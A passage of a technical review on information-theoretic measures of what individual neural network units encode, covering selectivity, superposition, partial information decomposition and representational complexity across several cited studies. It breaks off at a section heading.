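# Measuring what individual units of a neural network encode without human-defined labels

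## What a unit encodes, and why labels are usually needed

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple components called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation, a single number for each input to the network. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron's activation is zero on some inputs and positive on others. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

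Researchers usually measure what a neuron encodes by comparing its activations with labels. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they have a large set of photographs that people have already sorted, so they can check whether a neuron is active on ladybirds and silent on everything else. Language models and networks that learn from unlabelled data have no agreed list of classes. Partial information decomposition (PID), a method from information theory, is one candidate for measuring what neurons encode in such networks. It splits the information that several variables carry about another variable into what they share, what only one of them has, and what appears only when they are considered together. The same tools apply to larger components, such as the attention heads of a language model. The word "unit" here means any component whose activity a researcher measures, including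 a neuron.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which matches the one yes/no question needed to learn how it landed. A neuron that is active on a tenth of inputs and silent on the rest has a lower entropy, about 0.47 bits, because guessing "silent" is right 90% of the time.

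Mutual information is the reduction in that uncertainty when a second variable becomes known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give the example of two linked coins, each of them fair on its own, that land the same way 80 percent of the time. Seeing one coin leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty in the other, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. A neuron that is active on every picture of a cat and silent on every picture of a dog carries 1 bit about the animal, if half the pictures show cats.

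Mutual information is symmetric, is zero only when the two variables are independent, and picks up curved relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. However, it reveals little about the kind of relationship. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, their activity is related to some extent, but one might excite the other or inhibit it. Activations are real numbers, so an analyst normally sorts them into bins before counting. The examples below use the coarsest scheme, which has two bins, active and silent.

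### Measuring selectivity when classes are given

Selectivity is the degree to which a unit's activity distinguishes some inputs from others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure of it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the inputs of each class, take the highest of these class means, μ_max, and compare it with the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest:

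selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 on its preferred class and 0.1 on the rest has an index of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit whose mean activation is the same on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

There is an information-theoretic counterpart. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, start from the specific information of a class y, which measures how far the distribution of a neuron's activation T on that class departs from its distribution over all inputs:

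D(y) = Σ p(t|y) log₂( p(t|y) / p(t) ).

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its average over the classes, weighted by class frequency, is the mutual information I(T;Y). Amjad and colleagues define KL selectivity as its largest value for any single class.

The measures disagree about what a selective neuron is, and a small calculation shows how badly. Suppose there are ten equally common classes.

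| Neuron | Entropy | Selectivity index | Mutual information with class | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on all images of one class, silent on the rest | 0.47 bits | 1 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Active on all images of five classes, silent on the rest | 1 bit | 0.38 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Active on a random half of the images of every class | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first neuron scores much higher than the second on the selectivity index and on KL selectivity, but it carries less than half as much mutual information. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index and mutual information can disagree, because a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They also observed this in their image networks, where batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the units' selectivity index but raised their mutual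 information with the class.

A unit can score high on any of these measures without being important to the network's performance. When Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time, selective units mattered no more than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they mattered somewhat less, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it. Amjad and colleagues partly explained this by finding that neurons in later layers score higher and also duplicate one another more, so a ranking across the whole network puts replaceable neurons at the top. Within a single layer, silencing high-scoring neurons reduced accuracy more than silencing others, at least in networks with ReLU activations. With batch normalization or a different activation function, the pattern was unclear.

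Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity. They cut the average selectivity index in a CIFAR-10 network by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Bringing the index almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a network trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. So a network can hold all the information it needs about the classes even when hardly any single unit looks selective for one, which is a reason to want measures that cover more than one unit at a time.

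### What is left when nobody supplies the classes

Without classes, the selectivity index cannot be computed, because both of its means are averages over classes. Mutual information loses its second variable, so only H(T), the neuron's entropy, remains of H(T) − H(T|Y). Entropy is a poor substitute because it can be high in a neuron that carries no information about the classes, such as the third neuron in the table, which has the maximum entropy for a neuron with two states. As Amjad and colleagues put it, such a neuron may follow some highly variable property of the input that is irrelevant to the task. KL selectivity keeps the overall distribution of activations but has nothing to compare it with.

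Treating every input as its own class does not remove the need for labels. In a network with no internal randomness, the input determines the activation, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information between activation and input equals the entropy of the activation. KL selectivity then measures only how rare the neuron's rarest activation is.

Recent studies therefore still rely on labels. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables held emergency-department records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Knauer and Rodner computed the mutual information between each neuron and each code, ranked the neurons on each code, and turned each rank into a score that is higher when fewer neurons do as well. A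 neuron's selectivity for a code is its score on that code divided by the sum of its scores on all codes. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron paired with congenital malformations. The best neuron–code pair was statistically significant on two of the four prediction tasks.

The weakness of this measure is that the sum in the denominator includes only the codes on the list. Knauer and Rodner warn that a smaller set of concepts tends to produce higher values. Under their null hypothesis, in which no neuron prefers any concept, the average selectivity is one divided by the number of concepts, or 0.5 for a list of two and 0.05 for a list of twenty. A neuron that responds to something no code describes can also appear selective for a code that happens to correlate with it.

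Some measures need no class labels but still depend on a person's choice of what to look for. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged the image patches that most activate a neuron, giving more weight to those that activate it more strongly. One of their two indexes counts how many class labels are needed to account for most of the neuron's activity on those patches. The other measures how far the main axis of colour variation in the average patch departs from the black-to-white axis. This colour index requires no labelled images, but someone had to decide that colour was worth measuring, and a neuron tuned to texture would get a low score that doesn't show why.

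### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and mixed selectivity

The best-known difficulty with interpreting single neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on how fine-grained the labels are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in a language model that are active for both senses of the word "bank". When the labels are word senses, these neurons look like they encode two concepts. Most of them turn out to encode the word form regardless of its sense, so they would not count as polysemantic if the labels were words.

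The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and on this account each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must use directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover every feature to within a set tolerance.

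Their smallest example puts two features in one neuron, with activation h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. An activation of +1 means only the first feature is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither or both are. If each feature occurs independently on 1 percent of inputs, both occur on only one input in ten thousand, so a decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than half the variance, however rare the features are.

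Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons are no proof of superposition. Take two neurons and two features, with each feature on its own neuron. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, and the original features can be recovered exactly as f₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and f₂ = (n₂ − n₁)/√2. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, while superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which a rotation does not change.

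Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights can line up several features with one neuron early in training, and that further training then reinforces the overlap, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in networks with fewer features than neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

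Neuroscientists have a third term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, for instance to a particular picture only when the animal is following a particular rule. Mixing is proposed to help downstream neurons that compute weighted sums of their inputs. For example, no weighted sum of two binary variables, f₁ and f₂, can make a downstream neuron active only when exactly one of them is 1. If the downstream neuron also receives input from a neuron that is active only when both are 1, the sum f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ works. Rigotti and colleagues made the general point in 2013 with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. As Shi and colleagues describe it, nonlinear mixing raises the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies, and so allows a simple linear readout to make more distinctions. This proposed benefit is unrelated to fitting many features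 into few neurons. However, in the population models of Orhan and Ma, mixing made the individual variables harder to recover, and its effect was larger than that of halving the strength of the neurons' responses.

"Feature mixing" means that a unit carries information about several features at once, whatever the cause. Mutual information between one unit and a set of labelled features can detect feature mixing, but it cannot establish superposition, because no measurement on a single unit can determine the angles between directions in the whole layer.

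### Why one neuron at a time is not enough

Two small examples show what goes wrong when a researcher scores neurons separately and adds the scores. Let the class Y be a fair binary variable, and let X₁ and X₂ be two neurons, each either active or silent.

In the first case, both neurons are copies of Y. Each carries 1 bit about the class, but together they carry only 1 bit because their information is redundant.

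In the second case, X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is active. Knowing either neuron alone leaves the class at fifty-fifty, so each carries 0 bits about it on its own. Together they determine the class and carry 1 bit. This information is synergistic, meaning that it is available only to someone who observes both neurons. A search for informative neurons that tested them one at a time would discard both.

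Amjad and colleagues use redundancy and synergy to argue that their own single-neuron measures are insufficient, and their experiments suggest that redundancy occurs in trained networks. In the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to silence roughly the 250 highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. They also found that individual neurons carry more information about the class in later layers, although a layer's total information about the class cannot increase from one layer to the next. Increasing redundancy among later neurons would explain this. Their evidence for synergy is weaker. In the first layer of the same network, the neurons varied a great deal but individually carried little information about the class. Amjad and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons carry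 that information jointly, which is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require a measure of synergy.

### Four atoms and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced PID to make such statements exact. The neurons X₁ and X₂ are the sources and Y, the variable the information is about, is the target. The total information that the sources carry about the target splits into four non-overlapping parts, or atoms: the redundant information R, which each source provides on its own; the unique information U₁, which X₁ provides and X₂ does not; the unique information U₂, the reverse; and the synergistic information S. Ordinary mutual information then obeys three equations:

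I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

A researcher can compute every left-hand side from data. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so one quantity stays free. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R − S.

The left-hand side is the co-information, which information theorists used for decades as a joint measure of redundancy and synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts that Williams and Beer showed it is only the difference between the two, so it can be zero when a pair of neurons has neither or when it has large, equal amounts of both. Conditional mutual information does not help separate them. I(X₁;Y|X₂) equals U₁ + S, and *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* notes more generally that any other classical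 quantity for these variables can be derived from the three already listed.

If no atom may be negative, the equations imply that R is at most the smaller of the two single-source terms and at least the co-information. For the two copies, both limits are 1 bit, so R = 1 and the other atoms are zero. For the exclusive-or, the upper limit is zero, so R = 0 and the whole bit is synergy (S = 1). These examples are slightly misleading because the equations happen to determine every atom, which they don't do in general.

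The rotated pair of neurons is a more typical case. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent fair coin flips, and take f₁ as the target. The neuron n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 determines f₁ when the two features differ and gives no information about it when they agree. The neuron n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 does the opposite. Each therefore carries half a bit about f₁, and together they carry the full bit. The co-information is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and R can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If R = 0, each neuron has half a bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy. If R = 0.5, there is no unique information, and the full bit consists of half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. Every ordinary information quantity is the same in both cases, even though the information is divided between the neurons quite differently.

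Choosing between them requires a further definition, usually a redundancy measure, which is a formula for R. The other three atoms then follow by subtraction. There are many such formulas, and they can give different values for the same pair of neurons.

### Units as sources, or one unit as the target

PID requires a target, and the same network allows two quite different choices. Timme and Lapish call them diverging and converging arrangements.

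In the diverging arrangement, the units are the sources and the target is something outside them, such as the stimulus an animal sees or the class of an image. Information flows from the target to the units. The atoms then describe how much information about the target is repeated across units, how much is found in only one unit, and how much is available only from several units together. The copy and exclusive-or examples above use this arrangement.

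In the converging arrangement, the target is one unit and the sources are the units that feed into it. *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* describes this arrangement in the brain, where the target is a single neuron and the sources are its "parents", the neurons that send it signals. Redundancy is high when the parents supply the same information about whether the neuron fires, and synergy is high when its firing depends on the combination of their signals, as it would if the neuron computed an exclusive-or.

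The two arrangements can give different answers for the same three variables because the decomposition of mutual information, unlike mutual information itself, is not symmetric. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a stimulus is a cat, a dog or a bird with equal probability. One neuron is active only for the cat and another only for the dog, so both are inactive only for the bird. With the stimulus as the target, Williams and Beer's redundancy measure gives about 0.58 bits of redundant information, a third of a bit of unique information for each neuron, and a third of a bit of synergy, since neither neuron alone can identify the bird. If the cat neuron is the target instead, and the stimulus and the dog neuron are the sources, the synergy is zero, because the stimulus alone determines whether the cat neuron is active.

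The converging arrangement is attractive for a network without labels because every variable in it is an activation that a researcher can record, and nobody has to name a concept. However, it only describes how a unit combines its inputs. A neuron that computes the exclusive-or of two parents has the same decomposition whether those parents detect edges or French verbs. The diverging arrangement comes closer to measuring what a unit encodes, but it requires a target, which an unlabelled network lacks.

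## The case for decomposing information among neurons

A researcher who computes mutual information one neuron at a time cannot tell whether other neurons carry the same information, or whether the neuron holds part of a joint code such as the exclusive-or. The argument for partial information decomposition (PID) starts from this limitation. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, compare a joint code to an encrypted message kept in one place and its key in another.

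Conditional mutual information is zero for a neuron that others duplicate, but it adds unique and synergistic information together. A neuron that holds something no other neuron holds can therefore get the same value as a neuron that holds one part of a joint code. A researcher can interpret the first neuron by itself, but has to interpret the second together with the other neurons in the code. PID's advocates claim that only a decomposition can distinguish these cases.

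### How many neurons it takes to read the label

With three or more neurons there are more than four atoms, because a group of neurons can duplicate what a single neuron provides. One of the atoms for three neurons, written {3}{1,2}, is the information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together, and from nowhere else. Ehrlich and colleagues define the degree of synergy of an atom α as the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides it:

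m(α) = min |a| over the groups a in α.

The atom {3}{1,2} has a degree of 1, since neuron 3 is enough. The atom {1,2}{3,4,5} has a degree of 2. Representational complexity is the average degree of synergy, with each atom weighted by its share of the total information:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y),

where Π(α) is the size of the atom in bits. It answers the question of how many neurons someone has to observe at once, on average, to get a piece of information about the target. C is 1 when single neurons provide everything and n when nothing is available without all n neurons.

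For two neurons, the redundant and unique atoms have a degree of 1 and the synergistic atom has a degree of 2, so the formula reduces to C = 1 + S/I. Two neurons that each copy the class have C = 1. The rotated pair of neurons from the previous section has C = 1 if the redundancy is zero and C = 1.5 if the redundancy is half a bit.

Ehrlich and colleagues illustrate the measure with small codes in which every class is equally common:

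| Code | C |
|---|---|
| Four classes, four neurons, each active for one class (a "one-hot" code) | 1 |
| Four classes as two binary digits, each digit copied onto two neurons | 1.21 |
| Sixteen classes as four binary digits, one neuron per digit | 1.67 |
| Sixteen classes, sixteen neurons, one-hot | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two neurons with eight activation levels each | 1.89 |
| Parity of three neurons with eight activation levels each | 2.83 |

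They conclude from the two codes for sixteen classes that a layer must put more of its information into joint codes as it approaches its storage limit. The last two rows show that even a single bit can be spread across several neurons.

These values depend on the redundancy measure more than the intuitive definition suggests. In the second code, the label holds 2 bits and each digit supplies 1. A C of 1.21 means that 0.42 of the 2 bits count as synergy. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the redundancy must also be 0.42 bits, even though the two digits are independent. A measure that assigned no redundancy to independent digits would give no synergy here either, and C would be 1. Ehrlich and colleagues chose a measure called shared exclusions, which is also why the exclusive-or has a C of 1.89 rather than 2. Researchers can therefore compare C between networks only if they use the same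 redundancy measure for both.

### The fall in complexity during training

Ehrlich and colleagues used the class label as the target in all their experiments on trained networks. The first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its seven fully connected layers narrowed from 784 pixels to three successive layers of five neurons, then widened to ten outputs. A full decomposition is feasible for at most about five neurons.

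They also restricted each neuron to eight activation levels, both in training and in the analysis. Without this restriction, different images almost always produce different activations, so every layer determines the label exactly and its mutual information with the label never changes. Restricting the neurons' outputs also avoids a problem with earlier studies, which sorted continuous activations into bins after training and so did not measure the information in the network itself.

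Twenty networks, trained from different random starting weights for 100,000 passes through the data, reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on test images. C fell during training, so by the end more of the information about the digit was available from single neurons. C was also lower in each successive five-neuron layer.

The trend does not just reflect the hidden layers copying the format of the output, which was one-hot and so had C = 1. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks to output the digit in binary, a format with C = 1.46. C rose briefly after about 10 passes through the data, then fell below 1.46 in the hidden layers.

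The second network classified CIFAR-10 photographs. It had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and only the last layers had the eight-level restriction. Over 10 runs, it averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 68.9% on test images. In the two five-neuron layers, C stayed roughly level for the first 10 passes and then fell almost to 1, with lower values in the later layer.

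Ehrlich and colleagues also trained the digit network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. C peaked around pass 200, as training accuracy rose. C then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. They think this might help in studying overfitting, but they draw no firm conclusion.

Ehrlich and colleagues compare C with a measure by Reing and colleagues that needs no decomposition and instead averages ordinary conditional entropies over all groups of neurons of a given size. On the same digit networks, the Reing measure fell early in training, stayed higher than C, and showed no consistent decline from layer to layer. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer C partly because they would intuitively expect a steady decline across layers. That is a weak reason, since nobody has independently established how complex these layers are. Their stronger argument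 is that C has a definite interpretation as a number of neurons, provided one accepts a redundancy measure.

C describes a whole layer, so it cannot identify which neuron encodes which information. The individual atoms can, but there are 7,579 of them for five neurons.

### Redundancy first, specialisation later

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) had earlier studied how neurons divide up information in a generative model, which learns the distribution of its data. In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, they trained restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST. These networks have one visible and one hidden layer, and their neurons switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on the other layer. Although the model is generative, the visible layer included the digit's label as well as the pixels, and the label was the target of the decomposition.

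Tax and colleagues trained 100 networks with 20 hidden neurons each. They sampled pairs of hidden neurons, decomposed the information each pair carried about the digit, and averaged the results. Early in training, most of this information was redundant. Later, unique information overtook redundant information, meaning that the neurons had begun to specialise. Synergy rose throughout training. The main results used Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, and two newer measures gave the same qualitative pattern.

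Simpler quantities changed too. The mutual information between hidden neurons peaked partway through training and then dropped almost to zero. Around the same time, roughly half the neurons started to lose information about the digit while the other half kept gaining it, even though the network as a whole was still improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation, but one of their suggestions is that the declining neurons came to contribute mainly through synergy, which would make them look uninformative when a researcher tests them one at a time.

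The analysis of larger groups, of up to 12 neurons, covered only fully trained networks with between 20 and 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% in the smallest networks to about 5% in the largest, but individual neurons carried less information about the digit in the larger networks. Larger groups reached their peak share of synergy in larger networks. This suggests that analyzing only pairs misses more in a large network than in a small one.

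Ehrlich and colleagues make a similar criticism of pairwise studies, since they found that C, their measure of complexity, was high early in training, when interactions among many neurons matter most. C then fell, while Tax and colleagues found that synergy rose. Both can happen if single neurons gain information faster than combinations do, because Tax and colleagues measured bits of synergy within pairs, whereas C depends on the share of information that requires several neurons. The two studies also used different networks and redundancy measures, so comparing their results cannot settle much.

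### A bound on unique information

A variational autoencoder learns without labels by compressing each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructing the image from them. Researchers often want these variables to be disentangled, meaning that each one captures a separate property of the image, such as an object's size or position. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, express disentanglement in terms of atoms. The target is one property, the first source is a single latent variable, and the second source is all the other latent variables together. In a well-disentangled model, the information about each property is unique to one latent variable.

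Tokui and Sato avoid choosing a redundancy measure. Subtracting the second PID equation from the first gives

U₁ − U₂ = I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

If U₂ cannot be negative, U₁ is at least as large as the difference on the right, which uses only ordinary mutual information. For each property, their score, UniBound, takes the largest such difference over all latent variables (or zero if every difference is negative) and divides it by the property's entropy. It then averages the results over the properties. They derive similar upper and lower limits for redundancy and synergy.

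The mutual information gap, a popular score, compares the best latent variable with only the second-best, so it can miss information that several variables hold jointly. To show this, Tokui and Sato took an idealised model with five well-separated properties and added a noisy, rotated copy of its latent variables. As they removed the noise, UniBound fell to zero, which is correct because every property was now available twice. By their formulas, the mutual information gap keeps about 90% of its original value.

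They then trained four types of variational autoencoder, each with six latent variables, on two sets of computer-generated images. dSprites has 737,280 images that vary in five properties, and 3D Shapes has 480,000 that vary in six. They trained each model eight times and kept the best half of the runs for each score. One type, FactorVAE, tended to spread the same information over several variables. On dSprites, it beat a standard model on the mutual information gap but got a low UniBound score. Another, β-TCVAE, separated position and scale in dSprites but encoded orientation synergistically. Models with similar disentanglement scores can therefore fail in different ways, which might call for different remedies.

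This is some of the best evidence that a decomposition reveals something useful about networks trained without labels. But the measurement requires the true value of every property for every image, which is available only because a program drew the images. The bound would also be less useful in wider layers, because it is zero whenever the other units together contain at least as much information about the property as the unit in question, which will usually be true if there are hundreds of them. For the rotated pair of neurons, the bound is zero for each neuron, although the unique information could be as high as half a bit.

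### The next layer as the target

One way to avoid labels is to use another part of the network as the target. Proca, Rosas and colleagues did this in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), taking pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the joint state of the next layer as the target. They trained ten networks for each task, each with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. They used two redundancy measures for most of the experiments and got consistent results.

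The simplest networks learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. On both tasks, dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, raised the redundancy in the hidden layers, which makes sense because a network can't rely on a neuron that might be missing. Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks, ranking each by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially on exclusive-or. Networks trained with dropout to copy a bit lost little performance until more than half of their neurons were removed.

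In the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, class selectivity failed to predict which units mattered. In the removal experiment, a score that uses no labels did predict this, though in far smaller networks. Proca and colleagues give three possible reasons: synergistic neurons may carry more information collectively, the task may require combining inputs, or joint codes may simply be fragile, since losing one neuron destroys the information it encodes jointly with others. Their experiments do not determine how much each contributes.

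They found that synergy also increased when a network had to combine more sources of information. Agents in a simulated 3D environment first learned to find a reward whose position depended on the exclusive-or of two objects, then trained on a version with three. Synergy rose, although the agents never fully mastered the harder version. Making the agents travel further for the same reward did not increase synergy. In a third set of experiments, recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, learned pairs of decision tasks. Networks that practised both tasks together had more synergy when the tasks used different input channels than when they used the same one.

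Proca and colleagues predict that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables, will be synergistic, while neurons that respond to one variable will hold mostly unique or redundant information. They did not test this. If they are right, PID could help identify feature mixing without a list of features. But a high synergy score would not show which features were involved, because the next layer's state is also a set of activations.

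### Neurons that maximise chosen atoms

In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) use PID to train neurons as well as to analyse them. These "infomorphic" neurons have two classes of input. The receptive input carries the data to be processed, and the contextual input carries signals that guide the processing, such as a label or the activity of other neurons. The design imitates pyramidal neurons in the cortex, which receive the two kinds of input on separate branches.

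The neuron's output is the target of the decomposition, and the two inputs are the sources. Together with the residual entropy H_res, which comes from randomness in the neuron itself, the atoms add up to the entropy of the output:

H(Y) = U_rec + U_con + R + S + H_res.

U_rec and U_con are the unique information from the receptive and contextual inputs. The neuron's training objective, or goal function, is a weighted sum of the same five terms:

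G = a·U_rec + b·U_con + c·R + d·S + e·H_res.

The researcher picks the weights a to e. During training, the neuron adds up each class of input separately and fires with a probability that depends on the two sums. An algorithm sorts the sums into bins, estimates the atoms from a batch of examples, and adjusts the neuron's connections to increase G. This requires a redundancy measure that varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the group uses shared exclusions.

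This helps with interpretation because researchers know in advance what informational goal each neuron is trained to meet. In an ordinary network, training adjusts every neuron to reduce a single network-wide error, so researchers have to work out each neuron's role afterwards.

In the first test, which used labels, ten neurons received MNIST images as their receptive input, and each received one element of the digit's label as its contextual input. The weights favoured redundancy, so that each neuron would pass on the information shared by the image and the label. Average test accuracy was 89.7%, against 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard method that sets the upper limit for this design.

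The unsupervised test comes closest to what a label-free measure should do. Makkeh and colleagues generated 8-by-8-pixel images containing up to eight horizontal bars, each present with a probability of one half. Eight neurons received the whole image, and each also received the outputs of the other seven as context. The goal function contained only U_rec, so training pushed each neuron to encode information about the image that the others did not. Over 300 training runs, almost all the neurons came to encode different bars, and the layer's total information approached the full 8 bits. Average unique information reached 0.77 bits per neuron. In the rare failures, two neurons encoded the same bar, which resulted in low unique information and high redundancy.

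The atoms here show whether a neuron duplicates its neighbours without anyone naming the bars. However, a researcher still has to look at a neuron's connections to the pixels to find out which bar it encodes. The example is also very simple, with eight independent features and exactly eight neurons to encode them. The conditional mutual information between a neuron's output and the image, given the other neurons, came close to the ideal value of 1 bit. Maximizing this quantity would also have been a reasonable goal, but Makkeh and colleagues chose unique information to discourage joint codes.

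Two input classes are not enough for harder classification tasks. If every neuron in a hidden layer encodes as much as it can of what the image and the whole label share, the neurons end up encoding much the same information. In *What should a neuron aim for?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) add a third input class, which comes from other neurons in the same layer. This gives 18 atoms plus the residual entropy. A natural goal is to maximise the one atom for information that the image and the label share but the other neurons lack. Schneider and colleagues also searched automatically for good weights for the atoms, and they report accuracy comparable to that of backpropagation, the standard training method, in a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. This result depends on labels, because the label is one of the three inputs.

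### Redundancy in memory networks

A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states of its activity, so it can recover a complete pattern from a corrupted version. Makkeh and colleagues built a similar network from 100 infomorphic neurons. Each neuron received one element of the pattern as its receptive input and the activity of the other 99 as context, with a goal function that mainly rewarded redundancy. When the context carries the same information as a neuron's pattern element, the other neurons can supply that element if it is missing. The network stored 35 patterns, whereas a classical Hopfield network can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 14 at this size.

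Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, first analysed classical networks of 500 neurons. Below the capacity of 0.14 patterns per neuron, most of the information in a neuron's output was redundant between the stored pattern and the input from other neurons. Above it, recall failed, redundancy fell, and unique information from the other neurons took its place, as neurons were responding to activity unrelated to the pattern.

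Training networks of 100 neurons to maximise redundancy directly, with a simpler activation rule and better binning of the inputs than in the earlier work, raised capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron, more than eleven times the classical figure. Tuning the weights on all the atoms raised it to 1.7, against a theoretical limit of 2.

Blümel and colleagues also tried objectives that need no decomposition. When they maximised co-information (redundancy minus synergy), the network stored no patterns. Maximising the ordinary mutual information between the neuron's output and its element of the pattern gave a capacity of 1.62, as good as maximising redundancy. They explain that this mutual information is the sum of redundancy and the pattern's unique information, and that below capacity the network increases it by increasing redundancy. Above capacity, the mutual information stays high, but redundancy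 falls along with accuracy.

The decomposition explains why the simpler objective works and when it will fail, but the network can learn without it. The result also weakens the claim that only PID can provide a working objective. Here the pattern specifies the correct output for every neuron, so ordinary mutual information is enough.

### Which results used no human label

The studies differ in where human labels enter, if at all:

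| Study | Sources | Target | Human labels in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Neurons in a layer | Class label | Yes, as the target |
| Tax and colleagues | Pairs or groups of hidden neurons | Digit label | Yes, as the target |
| Tokui and Sato | One latent variable; all the others | Known property of the image | Yes, as the target |
| Makkeh and colleagues, digits | Image; label | Neuron's output | Yes, as a source |
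| Schneider and colleagues | Image; label; neighbouring neurons | Neuron's output | Yes, as a source |
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs of neurons | State of the next layer | No |
| Makkeh and colleagues, bars | Image; other neurons | Neuron's output | No |
| Makkeh and colleagues and Blümel and colleagues, memory | Stored pattern; other neurons | Neuron's output | No |

Only the bars experiment used no external indication of the right answer. The memory networks learned from the stored patterns, and Proca and colleagues trained their networks on tasks with correct answers or rewards before measuring them. All the label-free results come from networks with at most a few hundred neurons, and in each result the target is activity inside the network. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest taking the whole input as the target, which would bring the analysis back to what the neurons encode about the outside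 world, but they leave this to future work.

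## The case for measures that need no target

A full PID of five neurons has thousands of atoms, and adding a sixth raises the number to more than 7.8 million. A PID also needs a target, and a network trained without labels has no obvious one. Some researchers therefore avoid atoms and use ordinary entropies of the activations to try to determine whether the neurons in a layer duplicate one another or how many features the layer represents. *SΩI*, a paper on estimating one entropy-based quantity, adds that dividing variables into sources and a single target can be artificial and can make the results harder to interpret.

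### Total correlation, dual total correlation and O-information

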